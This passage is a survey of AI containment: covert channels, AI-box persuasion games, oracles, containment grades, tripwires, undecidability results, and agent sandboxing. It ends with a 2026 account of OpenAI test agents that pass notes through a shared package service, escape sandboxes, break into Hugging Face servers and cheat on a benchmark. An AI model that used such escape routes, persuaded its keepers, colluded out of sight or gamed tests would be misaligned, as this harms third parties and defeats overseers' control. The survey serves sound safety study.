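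He thought storage channels were fairly easy to block once the designers had found them. For bills and side effects, he proposed letting the customer decide what goes into the channel. The customer could calculate the bill from a published price list, and the operating system could make the program's side effects follow a pattern the customer had set, slowing the program down if necessary.

Blocking all leakage can take a lot of resources, so Lampson mentioned a less demanding option, which is to tolerate some leakage but cap the rate. A cap of one bit per hour, where a bit is the answer to one yes/no question, would protect a 1,000-character document well but an encryption key poorly. At eight bits a character, the document would take 8,000 hours to leak, or about eleven months. A 128-bit key would take less than six days.

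### When the program may be cleverer than its keepers

Lampson's opponent was the program's author. The program only followed instructions, so it could use only the channels its author had provided for. An advanced AI might look for channels while it runs and find some that its keepers have never imagined, which would weaken a defence that begins with the keepers listing every channel. Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy (2017), in *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment*, quote a security maxim on this point: "anyone can invent a security system that he himself cannot break."

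When nobody knows an AI's aims, its intended output may be the most dangerous thing it produces, because people act on it. Lampson did not have to worry about what the tax program's answer might give away, because the program returned it to the customer who had supplied the data. A leak in Lampson's sense also needs an accomplice outside who is waiting for the information, whereas an AI would need only a reader, who might not know he was helping.

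How much cleverer the system is also matters. Vinge imagined a prisoner that thinks a million times faster than its keepers, and called such a mind "weakly superhuman" because it is only a human mind running fast. He thought a "strongly superhuman" mind would be different in kind, and asked whether a dog's mind, running at very high speed for a thousand dog years, would ever reach a human insight. Keepers can partly prepare for a weakly superhuman prisoner by giving a team of clever people a long time to attack the container, but they have no comparable way to prepare for a strongly superhuman one.

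A system can be dangerous without being hostile. *What to Do with the Singularity Paradox?* (Yampolskiy, 2012) reviews proposals from five disciplines for dealing with the fear that superintelligent machines will be "too dumb to possess commonsense". Such a machine could do great damage by carrying out an instruction literally. Containment has the advantage that operators don't need to know whether a system is hostile or literal-minded, since a missing network cable stops both kinds.

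### Who inspects the results?

In Drexler's 1986 plan, people examine a confined machine's results before using them, a step Lampson had not needed. This works well when a result is easier to check than to produce. For example, structural engineers can test a bridge design by calculation, regardless of who or what drew it. The plan works badly when nobody can judge the result, or when the machine can win over the people inspecting it.

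In 2002 Yudkowsky set out to show that the person inspecting a contained AI was the weak point. People had repeatedly told him that programmers could seal an AI in its hardware, communicate with it only through a single text connection, and release it once it had convinced them it was safe. Yudkowsky replied that an AI far more intelligent than humans would convince them it was safe even if it wasn't. When they said they couldn't imagine any words that would change their minds, he offered to play the AI himself.

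In Yudkowsky's AI-box experiment, one person plays the AI and the other plays a gatekeeper who can release it. They talk in a private text chat for at least two hours. The gatekeeper may resolve beforehand never to give in. If he holds out, the AI player pays him a small sum, which was $10 in the first game (March 2002, against Nathan Russell) and $20 in the second (July 2002, against David McFadzean). Yudkowsky played the AI and won both. By his own later account, he played three more games after people began offering stakes of thousands of dollars. He won the first, lost the next two, and then stopped.

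The first two games had no agreed rules except the minimum time and secrecy. Yudkowsky wrote a fuller set afterwards and said he had followed the AI player's rules all along. Some rules make the game harder for the AI player, who may not offer real-world bribes or make real-world threats. Tricking the gatekeeper into typing that the AI is released does not count, because the gatekeeper must knowingly choose to let it out. Other rules make the game easier for the AI player. The gatekeeper must keep talking and decide alone, and he has full authority to open the box. If he asks within the game to test the AI's claims, the AI player decides the result.

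The people Yudkowsky was arguing with had said that no words could make them release the AI. Two wins were enough to answer them, because an ordinary human had apparently found such words for two gatekeepers. The games provide very little evidence about how often this would happen. If every game had the same chance of success, three wins out of five would be consistent with any chance from about 15% to 95%.

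The larger difficulty is the rule that neither player may reveal anything except the outcome, unless both agree. Yudkowsky's reason was that people who read a transcript would say they would never have fallen for it, and would learn nothing. He has a point, but the rule makes the result almost impossible to interpret. Outsiders cannot tell whether the gatekeepers gave in to something that would also work on a person guarding a dangerous machine, or to something that works only on a volunteer in a game where nobody gets hurt. Other researchers cannot try the same argument on new gatekeepers, and nobody can train guards to resist it. Yudkowsky himself called the results "strictly anecdotal evidence".

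In games played by other people, each side has sometimes won. *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost* reports a win for the AI player, and *I played as AI in AI box and it was generally frustrating* reports a loss to a gatekeeper who found the game uninteresting. A reader of the second account said he would respond to a real AI by sleeping on its argument and asking other smart people, which the game does not allow. *What The Lord of the Rings Teaches Us About AI Alignment* estimates that the AI side wins about half the time and doubts that the skill carries over to real confinement. If it did, Yudkowsky should be able to talk his way out of prison in a few hours, which seems very unlikely.

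A prison, however, does not let one guard release an inmate on his own authority, while in the game the gatekeeper can release the system alone. The results therefore apply mainly to containers that one person can open, and they are a good reason not to give one person that power.

### Sealed worlds, oracles and safe questions

In 2010, the philosopher David Chalmers proposed controlling what goes into the box as well as what comes out. Developers would create the AI inside a simulated world and let no information about the real one reach it. A system that knew nothing about humans would find it hard to plan how to manipulate them. Chalmers called the ideal case a "leakproof" singularity, but he recognized that no useful system could meet this ideal. Observing the simulated world lets information out, and people would have no reason to run a simulation they never observe.

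Security experts usually frown on defences that depend on the attacker's ignorance, which they call "security through obscurity". Babcock and colleagues argue that ignorance is a more reasonable defence for containing an AI, because its keepers choose everything it learns from. They cite a DeepMind program that learned to play Atari games and knew nothing else. It is less clear how much a very intelligent system could infer from limited data. Yudkowsky has speculated that it would learn a great deal about how the world works from a tiny amount, while Dileep George, a co-founder of the AI company Vicarious, has argued that acquiring knowledge takes a lot of gradual observation.

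Whoever is right, the proposal does not fit how developers now build their most capable systems. Developers train these systems on enormous amounts of text from the internet, including books on psychology and manuals for software that a container might use. Operators can hardly hide the existence of people from such a system, though they can still hide the details of its container and their own names and habits.

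Another approach is to limit what the system does. In the 2012 paper "Thinking inside the box", Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom examined the *oracle*, an AI that only answers questions. They discussed physical barriers, limits on what the oracle may know or say, and ways of shaping its motives, and concluded that an oracle might well be safer than an unrestricted AI but could still be dangerous. Lampson's no-memory rule also applies here, because an oracle that forgets everything between questions cannot spread a plan over many answers.

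If the agent that runs a company's servers were turned into an oracle, it would recommend commands and a member of staff would type them in. This would be safer if the staff understood the commands and refused the bad ones. But after a few months of good advice, they might well start typing whatever appears on the screen, and the agent would then in effect control the servers as before, only more slowly.

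In *Leakproofing the singularity*, Roman Yampolskiy (2011) brought this discussion back to computer security, using Lampson's vocabulary to define the "artificial intelligence confinement problem". In outline, the task is to keep an AI in an environment from which it cannot exchange information with the outside, by legitimate or covert channels, unless its keepers have authorised the exchange. According to Babcock and colleagues, the paper also proposed a protocol for communicating with the AI without letting hidden messages through, ranked levels of communication by how much information passes, and introduced "safe questions", which are roughly those that people could have answered themselves, given enough time. Yampolskiy claimed only that the protocol "might delay" the harm while people enjoyed some of the benefits.

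### How much can twenty answers do?

Ranking forms of communication by how much information they can carry is attractive because keepers can calculate the amount. If they ask twenty questions and accept only yes or no, each answer carries at most one bit, so the system can send at most 20 bits, or one of 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 different messages. If they instead accept a written report of 3,000 characters, about a page, it can carry up to 24,000 bits at eight bits a character, 1,200 times as much. The number of possible reports has more than 7,000 digits. An honest report in plain English would use only a fraction of that capacity, but keepers who don't know whether the system is honest have to plan for all of it.

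A system limited to twenty yes-or-no answers, or twenty bits, can identify the best of a million possible drugs if chemists have already listed and numbered them, but it cannot describe a drug missing from the list or explain why the chosen one works. A page of text might do both, but it might also contain computer code or a persuasive case for giving the system more freedom, and twenty bits are too few for either.

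The limit also has to apply to the whole time the system runs. If the system retains memory of earlier sessions, 1,200 rounds of twenty questions give it as many bits as the report.

Limiting the number of bits a system can output does not limit the harm it can do, because the harm depends on how people act on its answers. Suppose a government asks whether a new vaccine is safe for everyone and vaccinates the whole country because the answer is yes. If that one-bit answer is false, it could injure millions of people. A system whose twenty yes-or-no answers settle twenty decisions controls all of those decisions. It can choose among more than a million combinations of actions, all of which its operators have already said they are willing to take.

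Keepers can do better by asking questions whose answers they can check. Suppose mathematicians have a 600-digit number that they know to be the product of two primes, and they ask for the primes. The answer takes about 2,000 bits, a hundred times as many as the twenty yes/no answers, and yet it is much safer. Any laptop can multiply the two primes and compare the result with the original number. Since only one pair is correct, and the keepers can insist on having the smaller prime first, the system has no room to slip anything else in. All it can choose is whether to answer correctly. (It might also choose when to answer, but keepers can deal with that by releasing results only at fixed times, much as Lampson wanted the operating system to smooth out side effects.)

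Establishing that a vaccine is safe takes a clinical trial, not just a calculation. A government that has to run the trial anyway gains less from asking a superhuman adviser about the vaccine. Many of the questions people would most like to ask such an adviser raise the same problem, because they concern things people cannot work out or check themselves.

### Containers that researchers would actually use

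Most of the early proposals assume a superintelligence, which would require a nearly perfect container. Babcock and colleagues wanted a container that laboratories could build sooner, for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a system about as able as a human being at most mental tasks. In a shorter 2016 paper, they had asked for a container in which researchers could test an AGI safely and reliably without knowing its motives or abilities. A test is safe if the system stays in the container, and reliable if the system cannot tamper with the test. Disconnecting the system from the internet helps contain it but doesn't make the test more reliable, since the system may still be able to interfere with the programs that monitor it or alter the hardware it runs on.

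The 2017 guidelines break the work into seven problems. Developers must decide what aims and abilities the system might have, balance security against ease of use, choose the mechanisms, manage sensitive information, prepare the people involved, install tripwires, and ensure that the failure of one part does not defeat the containment as a whole. The balance between security and ease of use led to the most original part of the guidelines, which divides containment into three grades by how much it burdens the researchers.

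| Grade | Cost to the researchers | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Light | Little, because the tools are simple and convenient | Software sandboxes; firewalls; virtual machines (simulated computers running inside real ones) |
| Medium | Noticeable, but the work costs about the same order of magnitude as before | Live outside supervision, tested by drills; preventing the AI from building up knowledge of its researchers between runs; special hardware |
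| Heavy | So high that a laboratory with competitors would fall behind | A few yes/no answers, shuffled before anyone reads them; running the AI on data that stays encrypted throughout; a data centre in a very inaccessible place |

Earlier authors had concentrated on heavy containment. Babcock and colleagues thought that reasonable for a superintelligence, but they doubted that researchers would accept such handicaps, especially those who did not believe they were close to AGI. Light containment is meant for these researchers. It would probably not hold a superintelligence, but it might hold a weaker system, or hold a surprisingly strong one long enough for its makers to notice what they have built. Convenience also matters for security, because if a container gets in the way too much, sooner or later a researcher will disable an essential part of it to finish the day's work.

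For their guidelines, Babcock and colleagues looked up the major sandboxing and virtual-machine products in a public database of security flaws. In every product they checked, a critical flaw had been found within the previous two years. They thought people could probably find and fix all the flaws that are easy enough for humans to find, but saw no reason to expect any of these products to withstand a smarter-than-human attacker. That judgement looks at least as sound after the sandbox failures of 2026. They advised developers to combine different types of mechanism so that a single flaw would not defeat them all.

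AI systems are also hard to sandbox. They run on many connected machines at once, whereas most sandbox designers had a single machine in mind. They depend on graphics processors too, and the software that operates these is complicated and needs unusually deep access to the hardware. In 2017, Babcock and colleagues were not sure how best to deal with that.

Tripwires, which Bostrom had also proposed, are a natural addition to a container. A system with full control of its own hardware might remove them, but if developers place them outside a barrier that the system cannot cross, it can neither switch them off nor find out what they detect. Babcock and colleagues distinguished *semantic* tripwires, which respond to the content of a system's thoughts, such as a plan to deceive its developers, from *technical* ones, which respond to outward signs, such as code running where it should not. They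 recommended working on technical tripwires first because nobody yet knew what form an AGI's thoughts would take.

If an alarm shows staff exactly what the system did to set it off, the system can use the alarm to send them a message. Babcock and colleagues therefore suggest that alarms may have to leave out some of the details, though these are what an investigator would most want to see.

### Usefulness, people and rivals

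Critics object that a system must influence the world to be useful, so a container tight enough to be safe will also make the system worthless. Even Yampolskiy has co-written a version of this objection. In *Safety Engineering for Artificial General Intelligence*, Yampolskiy and Fox (2014) called it misguided to try to limit the harm from AI by constraining its behaviour, and argued for building systems that pursue what humans value.

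Three years later he and his co-authors on the guidelines gave what is probably the best answer. They agree that containment is no long-term solution, but want to use it to develop and test systems with better properties, such as a grasp of human values or a willingness to accept correction. An AGI with both properties would not need a container, though experience with software suggests that developers will not get them right the first time. For testing, the container has to let out only enough information to show whether the test went well, not cures or inventions.

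The answer has two weak spots. First, a system that is learning human values has to learn about people, and Babcock and colleagues acknowledge that the same knowledge would help it manipulate them. Developers therefore can't test such a system in anything like Chalmers's sealed world. Second, a successful test ends with somebody deciding, based on what the system has shown them, that it is safe to let out, which is the decision the AI-box games were about.

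The games also support the objection that people are part of the container. Persuasion is only one way they can fail. Staff under great pressure make mistakes, an employee might release the system out of conviction, and a rival or a foreign government might send spies. Someone without technical training might do a harmless-looking favour without understanding what it makes possible.

A laboratory can carefully select and train the few people who need to deal with the system directly, which is more than an ordinary company can do for all its employees, but those few would also face the cleverest manipulation. The laboratory could require several keepers to agree. If an AI has a 60% chance of persuading any one keeper and must persuade three who decide independently, its chance falls to 0.6³, or about 22%. But their decisions would probably not be independent, because an argument that persuades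 one well-trained expert is likely to appeal to others with the same training. Yudkowsky listed committees of gatekeepers among the variants worth trying, but said he did not have time to run them. A low limit on the number of bits the system can output helps more directly against manipulation than against bad advice, since nobody can make much of an argument in twenty yes/no answers.

The remaining objection is that containers slow research, which puts the laboratories that use them at a competitive disadvantage. Vinge's warning that competition favours machines without strict rules therefore applies to containers too. A laboratory whose container makes every experiment take ten times as long would fall behind a rival that works without one.

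The three grades are partly a reply to this. Babcock and colleagues expect responsible developers who know they are close to AGI to accept medium containment, because it hinders them without making them uncompetitive. They also argue for starting early, because some improvements require changes to widely used software, which take years, and because a container that is expensive for the first laboratory to build may be cheap by the time others need it. But the strongest containers are also the most expensive, and a developer has the most to lose by slowing down when its system is pulling ahead of all others, which is also when it is most likely to need a strong container.

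## Whether containment is impossible in principle

Babcock and colleagues treated containment largely as a question of how much effort it would take. Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021) argued in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* that no amount of effort could completely contain a superintelligence, because that would require a calculation no computer can carry out. The argument first appeared in a 2016 preprint of the same title, and it rests on a theorem Alan Turing proved in 1936.

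### The halting problem

Some programs finish, such as one that adds up a company's invoices, and others run forever, such as one that counts up from 1 until it reaches a negative number. The *halting problem* is to tell, for any program and input, whether the program will stop. Running the program gives the answer if it stops, but a program that is still running after a year might stop the next day or never.

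It can be very hard to tell whether a program will ever stop, even if it is only a few lines long. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) gives the example of a program that checks the even numbers from 4 upwards for one that is not the sum of two primes. The program stops only if it finds one, so anyone who knew whether it stops would know whether Goldbach's conjecture is true, which mathematicians have not settled.

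Turing proved that no program can solve the halting problem in every case. Suppose a program H could. We could then write a program C that takes another program's code and uses H to find out whether that program stops when given its own code as input. If H answers "stops", C runs forever, and if H answers "runs forever", C stops. When C is given its own code, it does the opposite of what H answers, so H is wrong. Computer scientists call a yes/no question *undecidable* if no program can answer it correctly in every case.

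### From halting to harm

Alfonseca and colleagues call a superintelligent machine containable if some control strategy stops it from acting whenever its program would harm people, and lets it act otherwise. Such a strategy needs a checker, Harm, that takes any program and any input and always answers correctly whether running the program on that input would harm people. Their proof that no such checker exists has four steps:

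1. Suppose that Harm exists.
2. Take any program T and any input I. Build a new program that first runs T on I, sealed off so that this part harms nobody, and then does something harmful.
3. The new program reaches the harmful part only if T finishes. It therefore harms people if T halts on I, and otherwise does not.
4. By checking the new program, Harm would tell us whether T halts on I. T and I could be anything, so Harm would solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

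It follows that no checker is right about every program and input. The proof is correct, but it does not show that a superintelligence would escape from any particular container.

To apply the result to superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that the machine can simulate any program, that its input can be anything, and that it has at least one instruction that harms humans. The last assumption ignores the purpose of most containers, which is to put harmful actions out of a program's reach. Lampson and Babcock's team took this approach instead of trying to predict what a program would do. If the agent that runs a company's servers cannot get the password to the backups, it cannot erase them, whatever program it runs, and we can know this without solving the halting problem. Finding every way a system could do harm, including through what it tells people, is still hard, but it is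 a separate problem from predicting what a program will do.

Alfonseca and colleagues also use Rice's theorem, which extends Turing's result to any property that depends only on which outputs a program gives for which inputs, provided some programs have the property and others don't. No checker can correctly decide, for every program, whether it has such a property. They conclude that we might not even be able to tell when a superintelligence has arrived.

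Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, replied that Rice's theorem does not cover *how* a program computes its outputs, which matters for containment. For example, a program might write a secret into its memory, erase it and then give a harmless answer, and anyone watching the memory would have the secret. Fox concludes that whether containment is decidable is still an open question. The point about Rice's theorem is correct but does not help developers much, because Fox also shows that properties outside the theorem can be undecidable. Fox suspects that containment is one of them, partly because of Yudkowsky's AI-box games. But those games were about whether a person can be talked into opening a container, which has no bearing on whether an algorithm can decide containment.

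### Refusing whatever cannot be certified

A container can block any program that nobody has shown to be safe. A checker is *sound* if it never approves a harmful program, and *complete* if it approves every harmless one. Alfonseca and colleagues require both, but safety requires only soundness. A checker that rejects every program is sound but useless, so the practical value of containment depends on how many useful programs a sound checker has to reject.

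Pérez-Acle considers a gatekeeper that reads programs written by an AI and looks for evidence that a machine can check in a finite time. If the rule is never to perform some forbidden operation, running a program will eventually expose any violation, but no sound method can certify every safe program. For any such method, Pérez-Acle constructs a program that searches for a certificate of its own safety and performs the forbidden operation if it finds one. A sound method can't certify this program, because the certificate would make it unsafe. The program therefore searches forever and is safe, because it never performs the forbidden operation.

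Pérez-Acle's simulations with 2.2 million random programs suggest that programs whose behavior is hard to determine are rare unless somebody creates them deliberately. An AI might create one, but a sound checker would refuse it, and no company would need such a program. A gatekeeper needs only a checkable list that includes everything it must allow and nothing it must refuse. A fairly short list of permitted operations might be enough for maintaining servers.

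Determining whether a program leaks a secret is harder than determining whether it performs a forbidden operation. Pérez-Acle counts a program as confidential if it publishes the same text whichever of two secrets it receives. Two runs that have matched so far may differ later, and if only one has published a word, the other may have stopped or may just be slow. A leak is obvious when the two runs publish different words, but no method can confirm every leak, and none can identify every program that doesn't leak. The definition also ignores timing, which a program could use as a covert channel.

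A list of approved tools fails if one of the tools can run other programs. Franco and Gershenson (2026), in *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, point out that an agent with access to an interpreter, such as Python's, can feed it a dangerous program as data while requesting only approved tools. The company would also have to check what goes into the interpreter, or run it somewhere it can do no damage.

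### Finite memory and time limits

Turing's theorem is about machines with unlimited memory, which no real computer has. A program with m bits of memory can be in at most 2^m states, so if it runs for 2^m steps without new input, it must return to an earlier state and repeat itself from then on. If it has done no harm by then, it never will, so whether it ever does harm is decidable.

Checking every possible state of a program is of little practical use, because 300 bits of memory, enough for fewer than forty characters of text, already allow about 2 × 10⁹⁰ states, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Pérez-Acle proves that any checker that is right about every program with m bits of memory needs on the order of 2^m steps for some of them, and needs roughly m bits of memory or more itself. Franco and Gershenson reach a similar conclusion about agents. If developers limit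 how long tools run, how much the agent remembers and how large its values can be, safety becomes decidable, but the problem is PSPACE-complete, which means it is among the hardest problems solvable with a moderate amount of memory, and nobody knows a method that is fast in every case.

Developers can ask a narrower question, such as whether a program will do harm within its next million steps, and answer it by simulating those steps, but this takes about as long as running the program. Pérez-Acle shows that no checker that is always right can be much faster in the worst case. A program could run the checker on its own code and then do the opposite of what the checker predicts, so any prediction that arrives before the million steps are up would be wrong. A faster checker must sometimes give no answer or a wrong one. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that no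 method can decide for every agent whether it will ever resist correction, but shows that checks over a limited number of steps can be efficient if they allow a small chance of error.

A time limit works only if something stops the program when the limit is reached. Franco and Gershenson describe a "slow copy" of a dangerous program, which first wastes enough steps to outlast the check. The copy is harmless on a computer that cuts it off but dangerous on one that doesn't. Simulating a program also doesn't simulate the world around it. Engineers can find out whether a program will delete a file within an hour, but whether its medical advice will hurt anyone depends on what patients and doctors do with it.

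### One system instead of every program

A developer usually wants to know about one system, and no single case is undecidable. The question of whether one program harms people on one input has a yes-or-no answer, so either a checker that always answers "yes" or one that always answers "no" is right about it. Finding out which one is right can be quite easy or as hard as proving Goldbach's conjecture.

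Alfonseca and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with *busy beavers*, programs that write as many symbols as possible for their size before stopping. No method can identify them at every size. When the paper appeared, about 40 machines with five states were still unresolved. In 2024, an online collaboration settled the five-state case with a computer-checked proof, which shows that people can solve particular cases of a problem that has no general solution.

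One system can still receive an unlimited number of inputs. Franco and Gershenson construct a single agent that runs a program on whatever input it receives and, if the program finishes, requests something dangerous. No algorithm can tell for every input whether this agent will be dangerous. The same would be true of the server agent if it obeyed any message of the form "run this program, then wipe the database". The company would do better to prevent any message from getting the database wiped than to try to sort safe messages from dangerous ones.

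The theorem therefore still limits automatic checking. Developers who want a guarantee have to restrict the programs they run, refuse some harmless ones, or wait a long time for an answer. Alfonseca and colleagues say that even the best case will have a small but positive error rate. This is true only if refusing a harmless program counts as an error, because a sound checker never approves a harmful one. They also concede that people use smartphones every day without proof that an app won't start a nuclear war, though they doubt that such practical safety would extend to superintelligence.

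Alfonseca and colleagues think restricted programs would not help contain a superintelligence, since problems such as epidemics and climate change require unrestricted ones. But a container can let a system run any calculation and restrict only its output. Roman Yampolskiy, who is very pessimistic about containment, noted in a preprint, *On Controllability of AI* (2020), that Alfonseca and colleagues had proved their result, "but only for arbitrary programs".

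### Systems designed to be decidable

The most direct published reply is to build only systems that can be checked. In *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (2025), first circulated as *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024), Melo, Máximo and colleagues propose starting from a few components proven to be aligned and combining them only in ways that preserve alignment. This yields an unlimited number of systems guaranteed to be aligned, but the guarantee does not cover systems built in other ways.

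Melo and colleagues also want every system to be guaranteed to stop. An ordinary neural network does a fixed number of calculations for each input, so it always stops. A "judge" program could then examine each output and replace any it rejects with a harmless one, such as an instruction to do nothing. A network that runs in a loop, as in an agent, may never stop, so the designers would have to add a counter that ends the loop.

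Melo and colleagues acknowledge that stopping is not enough to make a system safe. An agent can delete a database and stop a second later. The guarantee also depends on how well a judge recognises harm, and somebody still has to write that judge. The paper also treats very long time limits as manageable. It mentions 2⁸⁰ steps, which would take about 38 million years at a billion steps per second.

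Franco and Gershenson argue that agents that are safe on their own can be unsafe together. Suppose one server agent can read customer data but has no internet connection, and another has a connection but no access to the data. Neither can leak the data alone, but together they can if they are able to exchange messages. Melo and colleagues would have to rule out such combinations by proving things about the connections between agents as well as about the agents themselves.

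Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, objects that a system able to rewrite itself may not remain the system that engineers checked. The paper accepts that any one finite system is decidable, though deciding it is sometimes infeasible in practice, but proves that no algorithm can tell in every case whether a safe system will still be safe after its next change. It concludes that safety can be guaranteed lastingly only for systems whose behaviour has stopped changing.

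That conclusion goes further than the proof. A system that keeps switching between two versions, both of which engineers have proved safe, never stops changing but still has a lasting guarantee of safety. The theorem rules out a method that works for every self-modifying system, but developers can forbid self-modification or check each new version before it runs. Gumbau Mezquita discusses measures like these and their drawbacks, such as the wait for each check. A company running servers may find these drawbacks minor, but a laboratory racing its competitors may not.

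### Yampolskiy's wider case

Yampolskiy thinks the problem goes well beyond checking programs. In *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), he argues that people cannot remain fully and safely in control while benefiting from a superior intelligence. He considers the worst case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself, and distinguishes four kinds of control by how a self-driving car might respond when a passenger says "Please stop the car!"

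| Kind of control | What the car does |
|---|---|
| Explicit | Stops at once, even in the middle of a motorway |
| Implicit | Stops at the first safe place, such as the hard shoulder |
| Aligned | Guesses that the passenger needs a toilet and drives to a rest stop |
| Delegated | Waits for no order and stops at a gym, because the passenger would benefit from exercise |

Yampolskiy claims to prove that none of these can guarantee both safety and control. Against explicit control, he uses the order "Disobey!" A machine that obeys this order is disobeying, and a machine that disobeys it is doing what it was told, so it isn't simply under control in either case. This shows that no machine can obey every order that can be put into words. The same is true of soldiers, but nobody concludes that armies are uncontrollable. A machine that answered "I can't carry out that order" and went on accepting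 all the others would be controllable for all practical purposes.

Yampolskiy's argument against delegated control is about values. Yudkowsky proposed that an AI should do what people would want if they knew more and thought faster. Yampolskiy objects that those improved people might want things that we would hate, so following their wishes would take control away from us. This is a serious objection to that proposal. But Yampolskiy also claims that any superintelligent adviser must have different values from ours, since otherwise it would be of little use. That doesn't follow, because a doctor can share a patient's wish to get well and still be useful by knowing more about medicine.

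Yampolskiy offers no separate proof for implicit and aligned control. He places them between the two extremes and argues that people must give up control to gain safety, or safety to gain control. A graph shows autonomy rising and control falling as AI becomes more capable, but the curves illustrate his claim and are not based on measurements.

Yampolskiy has also argued that people cannot predict what a superintelligence will do, since anyone who could predict all its decisions would be equally intelligent. In *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution*, Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues (2026) similarly conclude from the theorems of Gödel and Turing that sufficiently powerful AI systems will behave in some ways that nobody can predict. But control does not require predicting everything. A beginner can't predict a strong chess program's moves, but can predict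 that it will win, and that it won't move a rook diagonally if the game software blocks illegal moves. A container is meant to enforce limits in the same way, though the analogy fails if the system finds a way around them.

The argument from unverifiability starts from the premise that if one program checks an AI, another must check that program, and so on without end. Gumbau Mezquita notes that Yampolskiy introduced the idea informally, and tries to make it exact by arguing that any supervisor able to check a general AI completely must itself be a general AI. But a supervisor can require the AI to supply a proof that its action is safe. Proofs are often much easier to check than to find, so the checker can be a small program that people can examine line by line. They still have to trust that program and the computer it runs on, which leaves some doubt, but the doubt doesn't grow with the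 AI's intelligence.

Yampolskiy supports his case with impossibility results from other fields. One of them, from control theory, concerns regulators that work by correcting errors. A thermostat, for example, reacts only after the temperature has drifted, so it can never hold the temperature perfectly constant, though it can still keep a house warm. The theorem is sound, but it applies to superintelligence only by analogy, and even then it rules out only perfect control.

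Yampolskiy also argues that if an AI resists control by malicious users, the rest of us lose control of it too, and if it doesn't, those users can turn it against us. Security engineers would reply that a system can distinguish between users, as a bank vault does. Such systems may be unreliable, but nobody has proved that they have to be.

Much of the disagreement is about whether imperfect safety is worth having. Yampolskiy writes that, where humanity's existence is at stake, "there is no such thing as partial safety". However, reducing the risk of catastrophe from 1% a year to 0.01% a year would lower the risk over a century from 63% to about 1%. Yampolskiy also allows that a system made somewhat less capable in return for control could be very beneficial and pose only a limited risk.

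## Containment in practice: isolating AI agents in training and testing

Developers test AI agents in sandboxes and restrict what the agents can reach from inside them. But in the summer of 2026, agents built on OpenAI's and Anthropic's models attacked real organisations during tests that should have been harmless. Some broke through a barrier, some used an internet connection that testers had left open by mistake, and some misused one that testers had given them on purpose. A stronger sandbox would have helped only against the break-outs.

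### How developers isolate an agent

An agent consists of a model and a program, often called a harness, that runs the model's commands. The model writes a command, such as one to list the files in a folder, then reads the result and writes the next command. The model itself usually runs elsewhere, on graphics processors. The sandbox isolates only the computer on which the commands run, so it limits the agent's actions but not the model's reasoning.

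A *container* is the most lightweight kind of sandbox in common use. Containers on one machine share its kernel, the core of the operating system, which shows each container only its own files and programs. They start quickly and use little memory, so developers can run many at once. But a flaw in the kernel may let a program in one container take over the whole machine. iximiuz Labs' *Thoughts on OpenAI's accidental attack against Hugging Face*, written by a container specialist, says that "containers don't contain" and that agents are already good at finding escape routes that combine several flaws.

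A *virtual machine* is a simulated computer with its own kernel. A program that takes over this kernel is still inside the simulation and needs another flaw, in the simulating software, to reach the real machine. Virtual machines use more memory and start more slowly than containers, and programs can still escape them. Schneier (2026), in *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent*, quoted a tester who had no doubt, after trials of GPT-5.6-Cyber, that it could escape an off-the-shelf virtual machine. The tester blamed the number of features an agent can attack, even ordinary ones such as a display. Developers can remove such features, but an agent without a display cannot test a program that people use with a mouse.

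Developers also restrict agents' network access. Cutting the connection altogether is simplest, but an agent that repairs software usually has to install other software first. According to OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face incident, its sandboxes had no direct route to public software sources, and an internal service fetched packages for them. This compromise kept the agents useful, but the service had an internet connection, so an agent that gained control of the service would have one too.

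An agent needs credentials (passwords or digital keys) to use other systems. Someone who steals a key that never expires can use it for years, but can do much less damage with one that opens a single machine for an hour. A company could give its server agent a new one-hour key for each job, but a job lasting a day would then need 24 keys. Some service has to keep issuing them, and an attacker who controls that service can issue keys to himself. Sharing a key between agents is convenient, but makes it hard to tell which agent used it or to cut off just one. Many of OpenAI's research workloads shared a key to the package service until July 2026.

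Developers keep runs apart by giving each one a fresh environment and deleting it afterwards. This fails if several agents can write to the same service outside their sandboxes, because one agent can leave a message there for another. The service is then a storage channel in Lampson's sense. A package store that agents can read but not change would close the channel, but someone would have to add any packages the agents turn out to need.

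An agent may learn a good deal from its surroundings even without messages from earlier runs. In April 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, put the open-source agent OpenClaw into a sandbox. AISI (2026) reported that, despite staff's initial precautions, the agent identified the institute by name, inferred who one of its operators was, and pieced together a timeline of some of the institute's research.

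Finally, staff have to be able to stop a run. They need a way to notice trouble, a working off switch, and someone with the authority to use it at any hour. Every false alarm interrupts an experiment, so people may hesitate to stop a run, as they did at OpenAI.

### OpenAI: agents that broke through a barrier

In May 2026, agents in OpenAI's training runs began leaving notes for one another in the package service, though most were supposed to work alone. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) dates the first note to 12 May, when an agent that could not get a file it needed asked whether any other agent had it. By 26 May, some agents had reached the internet, and they shared what they had discovered with the rest.

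OpenAI missed several chances to stop this. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent using the message board. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to a hacking test whose agents were using the board, but the staff on call advised that the test did not need to be stopped. The agents then sent the package service so much traffic that it crashed on 4 July. OpenAI blocked the flaws it had found, withdrew the shared key and rebuilt the service, then restarted its hacking tests on 7 July. By the next day, agents had reached the internet again and built a new message board.

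The test was ExploitGym, in which an agent must find and exploit a software weakness and retrieve a hidden answer. Agents that were stuck guessed that Hugging Face might hold material about the test. Between 11 and 13 July, they ran commands on 41 of its production servers and downloaded four private collections of code. Other agents gained full control of one of OpenAI's own research clusters. An alert on 19 July led OpenAI to discover the activity, and a day later it realised that its agents were behind the break-in that Hugging Face had made public on 16 July.

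The attack did not improve the agents' scores. Most of them already had the hidden answer, which they had also obtained by cheating. They had read about a published version of the test that checks how an agent found its answer, so they thought they needed more evidence, but OpenAI's version did not check this.

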